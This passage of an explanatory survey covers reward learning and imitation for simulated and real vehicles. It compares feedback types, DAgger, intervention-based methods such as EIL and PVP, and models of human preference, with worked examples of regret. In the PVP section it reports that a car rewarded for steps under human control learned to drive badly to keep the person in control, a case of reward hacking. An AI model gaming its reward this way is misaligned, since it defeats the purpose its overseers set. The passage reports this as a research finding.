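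Baur and colleagues found the opposite for demonstrations. They made one type of simulated feedback at a time less reliable than the learner assumed. In two grids, a learner that used all four of their types (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops) kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. When the single demonstration was unreliable, it kept only 38% in one grid and 50% in the other. Under the IRL likelihood, each demonstrated action is evidence against every alternative, so a bad action can mislead the learner more than one wrong comparison. Real people also make systematic mistakes, which a later section covers.

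### Combining the types

Metz and colleagues put the six learned rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They also tried giving more weight to networks with lower uncertainty. In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single feedback type. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average of the single types. They do not report a combined result for driving.

In earlier trials with HalfCheetah, combinations without corrections did better than those with them. Corrections had performed worst on their own, and averaging gives a poor reward function as much influence as a good one.

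Baur and colleagues instead learn a single reward function from all the feedback at once. The table compares this with averaging rewards learned separately.

| Task | Average of separate rewards | One reward learned jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a sparse reward | 94 | 100 |
| Grid with a cliff | 55 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 47 | 95 |
| Lunar lander | 60 | 94 |

A joint learner can use one type of feedback to fill gaps left by another. Separate networks fill those gaps arbitrarily, and averaging mixes the arbitrary parts with what the networks learned. But in the lunar lander task, demonstrations alone scored 116, so adding the other types lowered the score.

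The joint learner also received more feedback in total than a learner with one type. When Baur and colleagues gave every learner the same total number of feedback items, combinations of types still matched or beat the best single type in the control tasks. In the grids, using only one informative type often worked better.

### Return, regret and unseen roads

Metz and colleagues measured return, the true reward an agent earns, and compared it with the expert's. This gives the regret only if the expert is optimal, because

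regret = ( best possible return − expert's return ) + ( expert's return − agent's return )

They state that they had no optimal expert for any task, so the first bracket is unknown. The gap between agent and expert is therefore only a lower bound on the regret, and an agent that matches the expert may still have high regret. In Walker2d, the five experts scored between 3,098 and 5,860, with an average of 4,353. An agent that matched the average would have a regret of at least about 1,500, since the best expert scored that much higher. The ranking of the feedback types is more reliable, because the best possible return is the same for all of them and cancels out when one type's regret is subtracted from another's.

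The lunar lander score of 116 shows the same problem. An agent trained on a learned reward outperformed one trained on the true reward, so the reference policy cannot have been optimal. Treating it as optimal would give negative regret, which is impossible.

The driving experiments also did not test generalisation to unseen roads, because each agent trained and drove in the task that had supplied its feedback. Other cars may be in different places from one run to the next, but the researchers did not, for example, try a highway reward at the roundabout. They warn that the learned rewards are reliable only for behaviour similar to the recorded segments.

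Baur and colleagues tested their rewards under changed conditions, but not in driving tasks. They made movement in the grids less predictable, changed the proportions of a swinging arm, and increased the gravity and wind for the lander. They then trained a new policy under these conditions, keeping the learned reward fixed. Rewards learned from all four types of feedback generally held up better than cloned policies and most rewards learned from a single type. For the lander, rewards learned from demonstrations alone also held up well.

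### Asking during the drive

All the feedback in the 2025 driving experiments arrived before the new agent started driving. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, used the same simulator to study a car that asks for feedback while driving. The car first trains on many reward functions, which differ in the preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. During a drive, it keeps a probability for each reward function and can ask the passenger to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and overtaking.

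The car asks only if the answer is likely to improve what it does next. The value of a question is

E( maxₐ E( Q(s, a; w) | answer ) ) − maxₐ E( Q(s, a; w) )

The first term is the expected value of the car's best action once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of its best action without asking. The car asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds a threshold c.

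Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle and assigns a 40% probability to the passenger being aggressive and 60% to the passenger being cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to an aggressive passenger and 4 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 6 and 8. Without asking, the car slows down, because slowing down has an expected value of 7.2 and overtaking 6.4. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, the expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, so the question is worth 8.8 − 7.2 = 1.6. If the probability of an aggressive passenger were only 5%, the question would be worth 0.2, and a car with c = 1 would not ask.

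The formula printed in the paper differs from the researchers' explanation. The printed formula takes the best action for each possible passenger before averaging, so it gives 8.8 both before and after the question and makes every question worth zero. The version above follows the explanation.

The method assumes that the car will know the passenger's preferences later in the drive, which makes the future look too easy. It also assumes that the car will never ask another question, which may partly offset that error.

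Myers and colleagues compared their method with one that asks questions at random and one that asks when the car is very uncertain about the value of its best action. With simulated passengers, their method scored higher while asking fewer questions. Lowering c makes the car ask more often and generally improves its driving. Across different values of c, their method tended to score higher than the other two for a similar number of questions. Myers and colleagues then repeated the test with 22 people, who took five simulated drives with each method.

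| Average result | Value of the question | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question again at the next step | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The uncertainty method wasted most of its questions on repeats. The car's estimate of how well a drive will go can remain uncertain even after the passenger has answered, but a second identical answer rarely changes what the car should do. The speed result supports the new method most clearly. The differences in lane keeping were small compared with their standard errors, and passengers rated the new method significantly higher than the uncertainty method on only one of five questions, the one about whether the car asked at important moments.

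The simulated passengers had 487 sets of preferences, separate from the 100 that the car used to choose its actions, so the experiment tested generalisation to new passengers but not to new roads. It measured driving scores instead of regret and included no standard IRL learner.

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) does report regret, using a simulated driver that answered comparisons between driving styles. A learner that started with a model of human driving built from data had as little regret in its first round as a learner without the model had after about 60 rounds, or 120 sampled driving styles. As with DemPref, information about how people drive gave the learner a better starting point. However, a driver model also supplied the answers, so the advantage may be smaller with real passengers whose preferences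 differ from how people usually drive.

Myers and colleagues assume that passengers can answer immediately, but note that this may be difficult in city traffic. When there is no time for a question, a person at the controls can take over instead.

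## Takeovers at the wheel: learning from interventions on unseen roads

When a person takes the wheel from a learning car, they show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Demonstrations rarely include such recoveries, because a good driver avoids those mistakes. Most methods that learn from takeovers train a policy directly, without inferring a reward function, so behaviour cloning is the closest alternative.

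### Why a copied policy drifts

A cloned policy learns only from states that the expert visited. If it steers slightly too far right in a bend, the car ends up nearer the kerb than the expert ever was, and the training data contain no example of what to do there. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from familiar states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a worst-case bound on this drift. Suppose a trip has T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and the copied policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states on the expert's trips. Until its first disagreement, the car behaves exactly like the expert. The chance that the first disagreement comes at decision t is therefore at most εₜ, the disagreement rate at that point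 of the expert's trips. At worst, every decision from then on costs 1 more than the expert's would, so

extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε

In some problems, the loss does grow with the square of T, the number of decisions. For example, a car might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the road at each decision and no way to get back on. If each decision made off the road adds 1 to the loss, the average loss is about 5 over a trip of 100 decisions and about 19 over a trip of 200, so doubling the trip nearly quadruples the loss.

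### Asking the expert about the car's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy to copy the expert's actions.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

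The policy now learns from the states that it actually visits. To see how this changes the bound, start with a trip that the expert drives from beginning to end, and hand decisions over to the car one at a time, starting with the first. Handing over decision t changes the cost only if the car disagrees with the expert in the state it has reached. This happens with probability εₜ, measured on the car's own trips. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives the rest of the way. After all T decisions,

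extra cost ≤ u Σ εₜ = uTε

If the expert can always recover from a mistake within five decisions, u is at most 5. A car that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions then loses at most 0.5 over 100 decisions and 1 over 200, so doubling the number of decisions only doubles the maximum loss.

This advantage disappears when mistakes can't be undone. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin the whole trip, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again T²ε. The two values of ε may also differ, because the right action may be harder to learn in the unusual situations a poor driver gets into.

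### IRL can avoid drift by practising

Standard IRL also avoids much of this drift if the learner can try out its policy in the environment. The learner compares its own trajectories with the demonstrated ones and looks for a reward function that separates them. If the car keeps ending up near the kerb and the expert never does, the learner can find a reward function that penalises being near the kerb, then train its policy to stay away from it.

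In *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), Swamy turns this into a bound. Suppose no reward function that the learner considers can separate the two sets of trajectories by more than ε per step. If the true reward is among those functions, the learner's total loss over T steps is at most εT, up to a constant factor. Swamy compares three types of learner:

| How the machine learns | What it needs besides demonstrations | Growth of the worst-case loss |
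|---|---|---|
| Copying offline | Nothing | εT² |
| IRL with practice | Access to the environment | εT |
| Copying the expert's answers in the learner's own states | Access to the environment and an expert who answers questions | εHT |

H, like u, measures how much a single mistake can add to the loss if an expert then takes over. The three values of ε measure different errors, so the table shows how losses grow with the length of the trip, not which method loses least on a given trip. Irreversible mistakes worsen the bound for DAgger but not the one for IRL, because if the car goes over a cliff during practice, its trajectory immediately looks different from the expert's.

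The theory therefore supports interaction over offline copying, but not takeovers over IRL. The grid-world IRL learners in earlier sections knew the transition rule and could plan with it, which gave them the same protection as a learner that practises.

Practice can require a lot of search, however. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm can guarantee a competitive policy in the worst case. They also identify a condition under which efficient algorithms avoid compounding errors. Swamy reduces the search by starting practice runs from states along the demonstrations. On a real road, practice also leads to crashes, many of which a person can prevent by taking over.

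### What "no regret" means

Ross and colleagues prove their guarantee for DAgger with the theory of online learning. In each round i, the learner chooses a policy πᵢ and then incurs a loss. Here the loss ℓᵢ(π) is the average mismatch between π and the expert in the states that the car visited in round i. A learner is called "no-regret" if

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π)

falls to zero or below as the number of rounds N grows. The minimum is over single policies that stay the same in every round. The cumulative regret in the section on repeated tasks sets a higher standard, because it compares the learner with the best policy for each task.

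A no-regret learner can still perform badly. Swamy gives an example in which two options alternate, one losing 1 while the other loses 0, and a third loses 0.01 in every round. A no-regret learner must eventually do about as well as the third option. Without that option, the best fixed choice would lose 0.5 per round on average. A learner that also averaged 0.5 would have no regret, even though switching at the right times would have avoided any loss.

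For driving, the no-regret guarantee leads to a limit on regret in the usual sense, the loss relative to the best driver. For the best policy that DAgger produces along the way,

regret ≤ expert's own regret + uT( ε_N + γ_N )

Here ε_N is the mismatch of the best single policy the learner could have chosen, and γ_N is the average online regret. Only γ_N is guaranteed to vanish. If the expert drives badly, or if no available policy can imitate the expert well, the regret can stay high however many rounds there are.

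### Expert Intervention Learning: a small car on a known track

DAgger asks the expert to label every state that the car visits. People find it hard to say how they would have steered when they are not in control, and they tend to respond late and then overcorrect. In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), in which the expert acts only when the car's driving is no longer good enough:

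1. The car drives until the person takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control.
2. The learner labels the car's steps as good enough, except for the last 15 before the takeover, which it labels as bad.
3. The learner fits a cost to each pair of state and action. Good-enough pairs should cost less than a threshold and bad pairs more. Wherever the person drove, their action should cost less than the alternatives.
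4. The car drives again, always choosing the action with the lowest cost, and the learner refits the costs to all the data so far.

The car can learn from when a person takes over as well as from how they steer. An older method, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), copies what the person does during takeovers and discards the rest. Spencer and colleagues show that HG-DAgger can learn to recover well from bad situations yet remain arbitrarily bad at avoiding them.

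EIL also has a proven no-regret guarantee when the person only stops the car and never steers. Emergency stops were the weakest signal in the grid worlds, where the learner had to infer a reward from them. EIL needs less information because it aims only to drive in a way that would not make the person stop the car.

The researchers tested EIL in simulation, with a program as the expert, and on a real one-tenth-scale car, with a human expert. The car chose among 64 short paths using four features: leaving the track, curvature, distance to obstacles and distance from a reference route. In simulation, EIL needed less data than behaviour cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger.

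The real car had to learn a right turn without hitting anything. Behaviour cloning still failed after 1,680 steps of human driving. EIL succeeded after 1,120 steps in total, of which the human drove 311, or about a minute. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the human, but its car weaved from side to side because most of its training data came from abrupt recoveries. It scored 0.022 on the researchers' measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.014 for EIL and 0.011 for the human.

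The car was trained and tested on the same stretches of track, so its performance on unseen roads wasn't measured. The experiment also had no IRL baseline. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues measured how much worse the car's action was than the expert's, using the expert's cost function and a fixed set of states. This measure resembles regret for single decisions, but it leaves out the effect of drift. For the real car, they reported collisions, steering, distance to obstacles and the amount of data, but not regret.

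### Proxy value propagation: fifty new road layouts

Later studies tested takeovers on roads that the car had not seen. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic automatically. The car trained on 50 scenes with heavy traffic and obstacles, and then drove alone on 50 others. Their method, proxy value propagation (PVP), trains a network to estimate the value of each action without ever seeing a reward:

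1. The car drives, and the person holds down a button to take over at any time. During a takeover, the system records both the person's action and the action the car would have taken.
2. The network learns to give the person's action a value of +1 and the car's rejected action a value of −1.
3. For every step, including those without a takeover, the network also learns to make the value of an action equal to γ times the value of the best action in the next state. This spreads the values from takeovers to the rest of the drive.
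4. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest values. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers, so that these do not get lost among the much larger number of ordinary steps.

Treating +1 as a reward instead of a value does not work. In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues gave the car a reward of +1 for every step under human control, and it learned to drive badly because that kept the person in control.

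Five students with driving licences and video-game experience supervised the cars. Each first completed at least ten successful practice drives in every environment. Training with a gamepad took about an hour. The table shows results from a keyboard version of the task.

| Driver | Steps of human driving | Crashes in training | Success on unseen roads | Return | Crashes per unseen drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
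| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | – | 7% | 113 | 2.2 |
| GAIL | 30,000 | 25,900 | 0% | 82 | 1.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 56 | 5% | 116 | 2.0 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 52 | 47% | 226 | 1.5 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 130 | 14% | 143 | 1.6 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 354 | 0.9 |
| SAC, given the simulator's reward | 0 | 2,760 | 82% | 387 | 0.7 |
| Human | – | – | 97% | 348 | 0.4 |

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is related to IRL. It trains a network to distinguish the person's driving from the car's, and rewards the car when the network classifies the car's driving as the person's. IWR (intervention weighted regression) and HACO (human-AI copilot optimisation) are earlier methods for learning from takeovers. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

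PVP succeeded far more often than the other methods that learn from people, and needed the least human driving. HG-DAgger did no better than behaviour cloning, so learning from takeovers doesn't always help. When Peng and colleagues removed step 3 from PVP, its success rate fell to 22%.

Swamy's bound applies only once the learner has nearly matched the demonstrations. GAIL was still far from matching them after two million steps of practice, so its failure does not contradict the bound. The failure also does not fully test standard IRL, because the trained GAIL policy drove on the new roads without using a learned reward to plan a route for each one.

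The takeover methods caused far fewer crashes in training than GAIL or SAC did. But on unseen roads, PVP crashed slightly more often per drive than SAC and more than twice as often as the human. The researchers scored each method at its best point in training, which tends to make every method look better. They also ran the other takeover methods fewer times than the algorithms that needed no person.

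PVP also worked in two other driving environments. In the game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned a driving task in 16 minutes. In the simulator CARLA, it reached its destination in 73% of drives, compared with 60% for IWR and 20% for behaviour cloning, but the CARLA test roads were not separate from the training roads.

### Why return does not give the regret

Peng and colleagues report success, return and crashes but not regret. As in the experiments of Metz and colleagues, the gap between PVP's return and the expert's would not equal the regret, because the human expert was not optimal under the simulator's reward. SAC's return was 39 points higher than the human's. It was also about 33 points higher than PVP's, so PVP's regret was at least that large.

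The simulator's reward may also not be the right one for measuring regret. SAC collected more reward than the human but crashed more often and reached its destination less often. Someone who cares mainly about arriving safely would prefer the human's driving. Unlike the simulated people in earlier sections, this person had their own idea of good driving, and the simulator's reward was only a rough measure of it.

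### Predicting the next moments at each takeover

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address a drawback of careful supervision. A person who takes over early keeps the car out of danger, but the car then never learns what to do in the dangerous states that it would have reached. Their method, published in October 2025, fills the gap with predicted states:

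1. Once a second, the system predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its current action, and shows the path on the screen.
2. If the path leads to a crash or another failure, the person takes over.
3. At each step of the takeover, the system predicts the next four states that the car would have reached by repeating its own action.
4. In the current state and each predicted one, the learner records a preference for the person's action over the car's.
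5. The policy learns to copy the person's actual driving and to satisfy these preferences.

For a preference between the person's action a⁺ and the car's action a⁻ in state s, the policy minimises

−log σ( β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s) )

This is the choice model for comparisons, with the policy's log-probability in place of a reward. One takeover therefore produces several comparisons between actions without the person answering any questions.

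Five students with driving licences trained cars in the MetaDrive simulator for about 12 minutes each. After 10,000 steps, of which people drove 2,900, the cars reached their destination on 76% of drives on separate test roads. With the same total number of steps, PVP reached 46% and EIL 1%. PVP had done better in its own study, but after four times as many steps. EIL may have failed because each observation here contained 259 numbers, whereas it had earlier used four hand-picked features. GAIL reached 14% with 20,000 steps of demonstrations and a million steps of practice, and behaviour cloning never succeeded.

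Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trained neural network as the supervisor. Their method reached 80% success after 6,000 steps, close to the supervisor's 83%, while PVP reached 56% and GAIL 34% with more data. In another test with a neural supervisor, removing the preferences reduced success from 81% to 42%. The predicted states therefore made a large difference even without a human supervisor who could benefit from seeing the on-screen path.

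The number of predicted states matters because the method assumes that the person's action would still be right in all of them. Steering left to avoid a parked van may be right now and half a second later, but after two seconds it could take the car into oncoming traffic. Success rose as the researchers increased the number of predicted states from two to four, and eventually fell when they went further. Their theorem describes the same trade-off:

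person's value − car's value = O( √( ε + δ(pref) ) + δ(dist) )

Here ε measures how well the policy fits the preferences, δ(pref) measures how often the borrowed actions are wrong, and δ(dist) measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the car visits. Longer predictions increase δ(pref) but reduce δ(dist).

The theorem limits the gap between the car and the person, but not regret against the best driver. The experiments measure success, return and the proportion of the route completed. Crashes appear in the training plots but not in the table for the test roads.

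The predictions do not have to be perfect. A simple formula for the car's motion, which treats all other traffic as stationary, gave almost the same success rate as the full simulator (78% against 81%). In both MetaDrive studies, though, the same generator produced the training and test roads, so the cars faced new layouts of familiar elements. This is an easier test than driving on a new kind of road.

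### Robots in a corridor and a car park

Peng, Liu and Zhou tested takeovers on real robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (March 2025). They combined PVP with behaviour cloning, so the policy chooses actions with high values while staying close to what the person did during takeovers. A wheeled delivery robot learned to move along a corridor using camera and depth images. That robot and a four-legged one learned to follow a person around an empty car park. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

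The only baseline was behaviour cloning, with about 2,000 steps of demonstrations. The researchers ran 20 trials of each test.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, four-legged robot: person turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

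The sharp turn is the clearest example of drift. Neither robot had been shown this movement in training. When the person turned away, the cloned robot lost sight of them and could not recover, because its demonstrator had almost always kept the person in view. The robot that learned from takeovers had already lost people during training and had seen how its supervisor found them again.

These are success rates, not regret, and there was no IRL learner. The corridor tests changed the obstacles and the people, but apparently not the building. Peng and colleagues also tested their method in simulation on 50 unseen MetaDrive scenes, with a trained program as the supervisor. The method completed more drives than EIL and HACO, and needed fewer takeovers than either of them or the original PVP.

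### Late takeovers and silence

When a person takes over late, the car's mistake falls in the part of the drive that looks acceptable. EIL allows for this by labelling the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, but it would still label some bad steps as good if the person reacted more slowly than that. PVP does not explicitly allow for reaction time. It gives low values to the actions the car proposes during the takeover, although the real mistake may have come a second earlier. Showing people the predicted path helps them take over sooner if the prediction includes the danger.

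A person who doesn't intervene may approve of the driving, may not have noticed a problem, or may not think it worth correcting. EIL treats all three as approval. In simulated experiments, Spencer and colleagues varied how badly the car had to drive before the expert took over. An expert who was too strict did most of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from. One who was too lenient helped so little that the car failed to learn.

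Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, measured the harm from a teacher's silence more directly. A simulated car followed routes through three houses while programmed teachers corrected it to keep it away from things such as doors, stairs or chairs. Because the researchers knew each teacher's hidden cost function, they could calculate the regret of each decision, meaning how much worse the car's choice was than the teacher's best choice.

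Their theorem limits the total of these losses over T rounds to order √T / α, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the corrections point towards what the teacher wants. In the experiments, however, the teachers corrected only losses above a threshold. In two of the three houses, the corrections tapered off while the loss was still well above zero. When the researchers varied the threshold in one house, a car with a strict teacher learned to avoid the stairs and chairs, but one with a lenient teacher just followed the route.

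The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the learner sees a penalty whenever the teacher is dissatisfied, and a teacher who stays silent gives no penalty. The total loss can then grow in proportion to T, as with the tolerance ε in repeated IRL.

### Tired or unskilled supervisors

Peng and colleagues' PVP study limits the harm that inattention can do during training. Suppose that in a fraction κ of steps, the car does something undesirable and the person fails to step in. Suppose also that the person drives in a fraction ψ of steps and makes mistakes in a fraction ε of their own actions. The discounted number of undesirable actions is then at most

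( κ + εψ ) / ( 1 − γ )

With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.74. If a tired supervisor misses more problems and κ rises to 0.05, the limit rises to 5.74. The supervisor's driving mistakes matter less here, because they count only while the supervisor is driving. The formula applies to training and does not predict how well the car will drive afterwards.

The design of the learner affects how tiring it is to supervise. Participants complained that cars with randomness in their actions swerved unpredictably and were hard to correct. In CARLA, adding randomness to PVP's actions nearly doubled the human driving needed and cut its success rate from 73% to 20% of drives. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less stress, the five students gave PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. Each session lasted at most an hour, followed by at least three hours' rest, so the study did not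 test how well people supervise a car over a full working day.

All these driving methods also rely on the supervisor's skill, because they treat the supervisor's actions as correct. PVP gives a clumsy swerve the same value, +1, as a smooth one, and its developers warn that poor human driving harms learning. Their participants were licensed drivers who had practised in the simulator, so the results may not hold for ordinary passengers.

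Even a skilled driver may teach the car to drive more aggressively than they would want as a passenger, a mismatch that Basu and colleagues found. A passenger who takes over because the car is following too closely shows what they dislike. But if they then leave a gap that is still shorter than they would want as a passenger, the car learns to copy that gap.

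## A delivery task with real preferences: when the model of the person is wrong

Copying a driver assumes that people drive the way they want to be driven, while learning from comparisons assumes that they choose the option with more reward, apart from random mistakes. Most simulations can't test the second assumption, because they generate the choices with the same formula that the learner uses to interpret them. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it by asking people to compare short stretches of driving in a simulated delivery task.

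### Two models of what people prefer

In the delivery task, a van moves one cell at a time across a grid. An ordinary move has a reward of −1, and a move onto brick has a reward of −2. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the run. Some cells hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, but a coin at best cancels the −1 for a move. Participants saw two three-move segments and chose the one they preferred.

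The usual model of their choice adds up the reward within each segment, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return:

P( ξ₁ over ξ₂ ) = σ( r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂) )

This is the choice model from the first section, with σ(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−x) ). It ignores where a segment leaves the van. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions:

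ρ(ξ) = Σ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) )

P( ξ₁ over ξ₂ ) = σ( ρ(ξ₂) − ρ(ξ₁) )

V*(s) is the most reward the van can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it first takes action a. Each term is therefore the amount that one action throws away. If actions have certain outcomes, the values in the middle cancel and leave

ρ(ξ) = V*(start) − ( r(ξ) + V*(end) )

Knox and colleagues call ρ the regret of the segment that a person is judging, measured under that person's own reward. The regret used to score learners is a different quantity, which measures the policy that the machine adopts after learning. A machine that uses the regret preference model can still score badly.

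Suppose the van is six ordinary moves from the destination. In one segment it drives three cells further away and picks up a coin on the last move. In the other it drives three cells closer. From the start, the best the van can do is lose 1 on each of the first five moves and gain 50 on the sixth, so V* is 45.

| | Away, with a coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the segment | −2 | −3 |
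| V* at the start | 45 | 45 |
| V* at the end | 42 | 48 |
| Regret of the segment | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial return model | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Chance of being preferred, regret preference model | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The partial return model favours driving the wrong way to collect one coin. The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, because there is nothing left to gain afterwards. The choice between them matters for short segments like those in the driving simulations of Metz and colleagues, whose program picked the segment with the higher return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem by having its simulated people compare whole trajectories, although this makes it harder for the learner to work out which step led to a choice.

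### How 50 people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online. Participants first learned the rules by driving the van, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences.

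The researchers scored each model on preferences they had not used to fit it. The score is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's answer. The last column converts this average back into a probability.

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret preference | 0.573 | 56% |
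| Separate weights for start value, reward and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret preference model fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well, partly because participants could answer "same", which no model can predict with a loss below 0.693. The researchers chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap between the models might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

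A separate test supports the idea that people consider more than the reward in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more. In the model of participants' preferences in the last row of the table, the end of the segment gets 94% as much weight as the reward along the way, but the start gets only 53%. The regret preference model gives all three equal weight. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another model between the two, partly because the regret preference model assumes that people can work out how good each action is.

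### What the preferences can identify

Suppose a learner had unlimited preferences over every pair of segments of a given length. Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret preference model, any reward function that fits these preferences perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is because optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in every state.

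The partial return model offers no such guarantee, partly because adding a constant to every reward changes none of its predictions. If a learner adds 2 to every reward in the delivery task, both three-move segments gain 6 and the difference between them stays the same. But an ordinary move now has a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the van gets the most reward by never arriving.

Outcomes that depend on chance cause another problem. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, but the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Under the regret preference model, a person prefers the gamble with that prize, even in a segment where it loses, because gambling was the better decision.

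The theorem assumes that people follow the model, but the 50 participants did so only roughly. It also covers only the map on which they gave their preferences, so the ambiguity described in the section on fifty maps remains.

### The policies that resulted

Knox and colleagues could score the learned policies against the reward because they had taught it to the participants. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, so the normalised regret is 1 minus the score.

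They collected the preferences in two stages. With the 1,437 preferences from the first stage, the regret preference model gave a normalised regret of 0.001 and the partial return model gave 13.7. The partial return model's regret was so large because both segments in every pair contained the same number of ordinary moves, so the learner had no evidence about whether an extra move is good or bad.

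The researchers then collected more comparisons to help the partial return model, including some with segments that end early. They also set the reward after the end of a run to zero, which stops the learner from adding a constant to every reward. With these changes, both models led to near-optimal policies whenever the learner had about 180 preferences or more. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret preference model led to near-optimal policies more often. The difference of 13.7 therefore came mostly from the kinds of comparisons missing from the first set, and the regret preference model's lasting advantage is that it needs fewer preferences.

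Simulated preferences on 100 random maps gave a similar result. When each model learned from choices it had generated itself, the regret preference model produced near-optimal policies on 83 maps after 30 preferences, against 73 for partial return. After 3,000 preferences, it did so on 96 maps, against 91. When each model instead learned from choices the other had generated, the regret preference model did worse than the partial return model, so it may be the riskier assumption if people do not follow it.

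To test generalisation, Knox and colleagues used the rewards learned from human preferences to plan on 100 new maps. The two models did not differ significantly at any amount of training data (p > 0.2).

The learners had only six reward weights, for things such as coins and brick, which limited how wrong they could be. A learner that can give every move in every cell its own reward could make a mistake that does not show until the map changes. On ordinary road, a move towards the destination has a regret of 0, and a move away has a regret of 2, one for the move and one for coming back. If people judge segments by regret and the learner assumes they use partial return, the learner can fit their choices perfectly by giving these moves rewards of 0 and −2. The van then drives correctly on the original map, but if someone moves the destination, it still heads for the old one. *Learning Optimal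 Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this without changing what participants wanted:

- Showing participants the partial return or regret of each segment brought their choices close to the chosen model. It requires the true reward, so it serves only as a proof of concept.
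- Training people to judge by one of the models also worked well on the task they had trained on. When they had to apply the training to a new task, they followed neither model, possibly because they were tired.
- Rewording the question moved people towards the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

Rewording takes almost no effort, so it is the easiest to use with real passengers. Training could fail to carry over to new tasks, just as a learned reward can fit only one map, and researchers need it to work on tasks where nobody knows the reward.

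### Demonstrators who are still learning

Standard IRL makes a similar assumption when it treats demonstrations as optimal or nearly so. A person who is new to a city takes bad routes at first, and a machine that assumes the person prefers those routes will infer the wrong reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches such a person choose repeatedly among the same actions. The machine sees the choices but not their rewards, which only the person sees.

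In their first model, the person is a no-regret learner, as defined in the previous section. If R(a) is the reward of action a, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a* is the best action, then

Σ ( R(a*) − R(aₜ) ) ≤ f(T)

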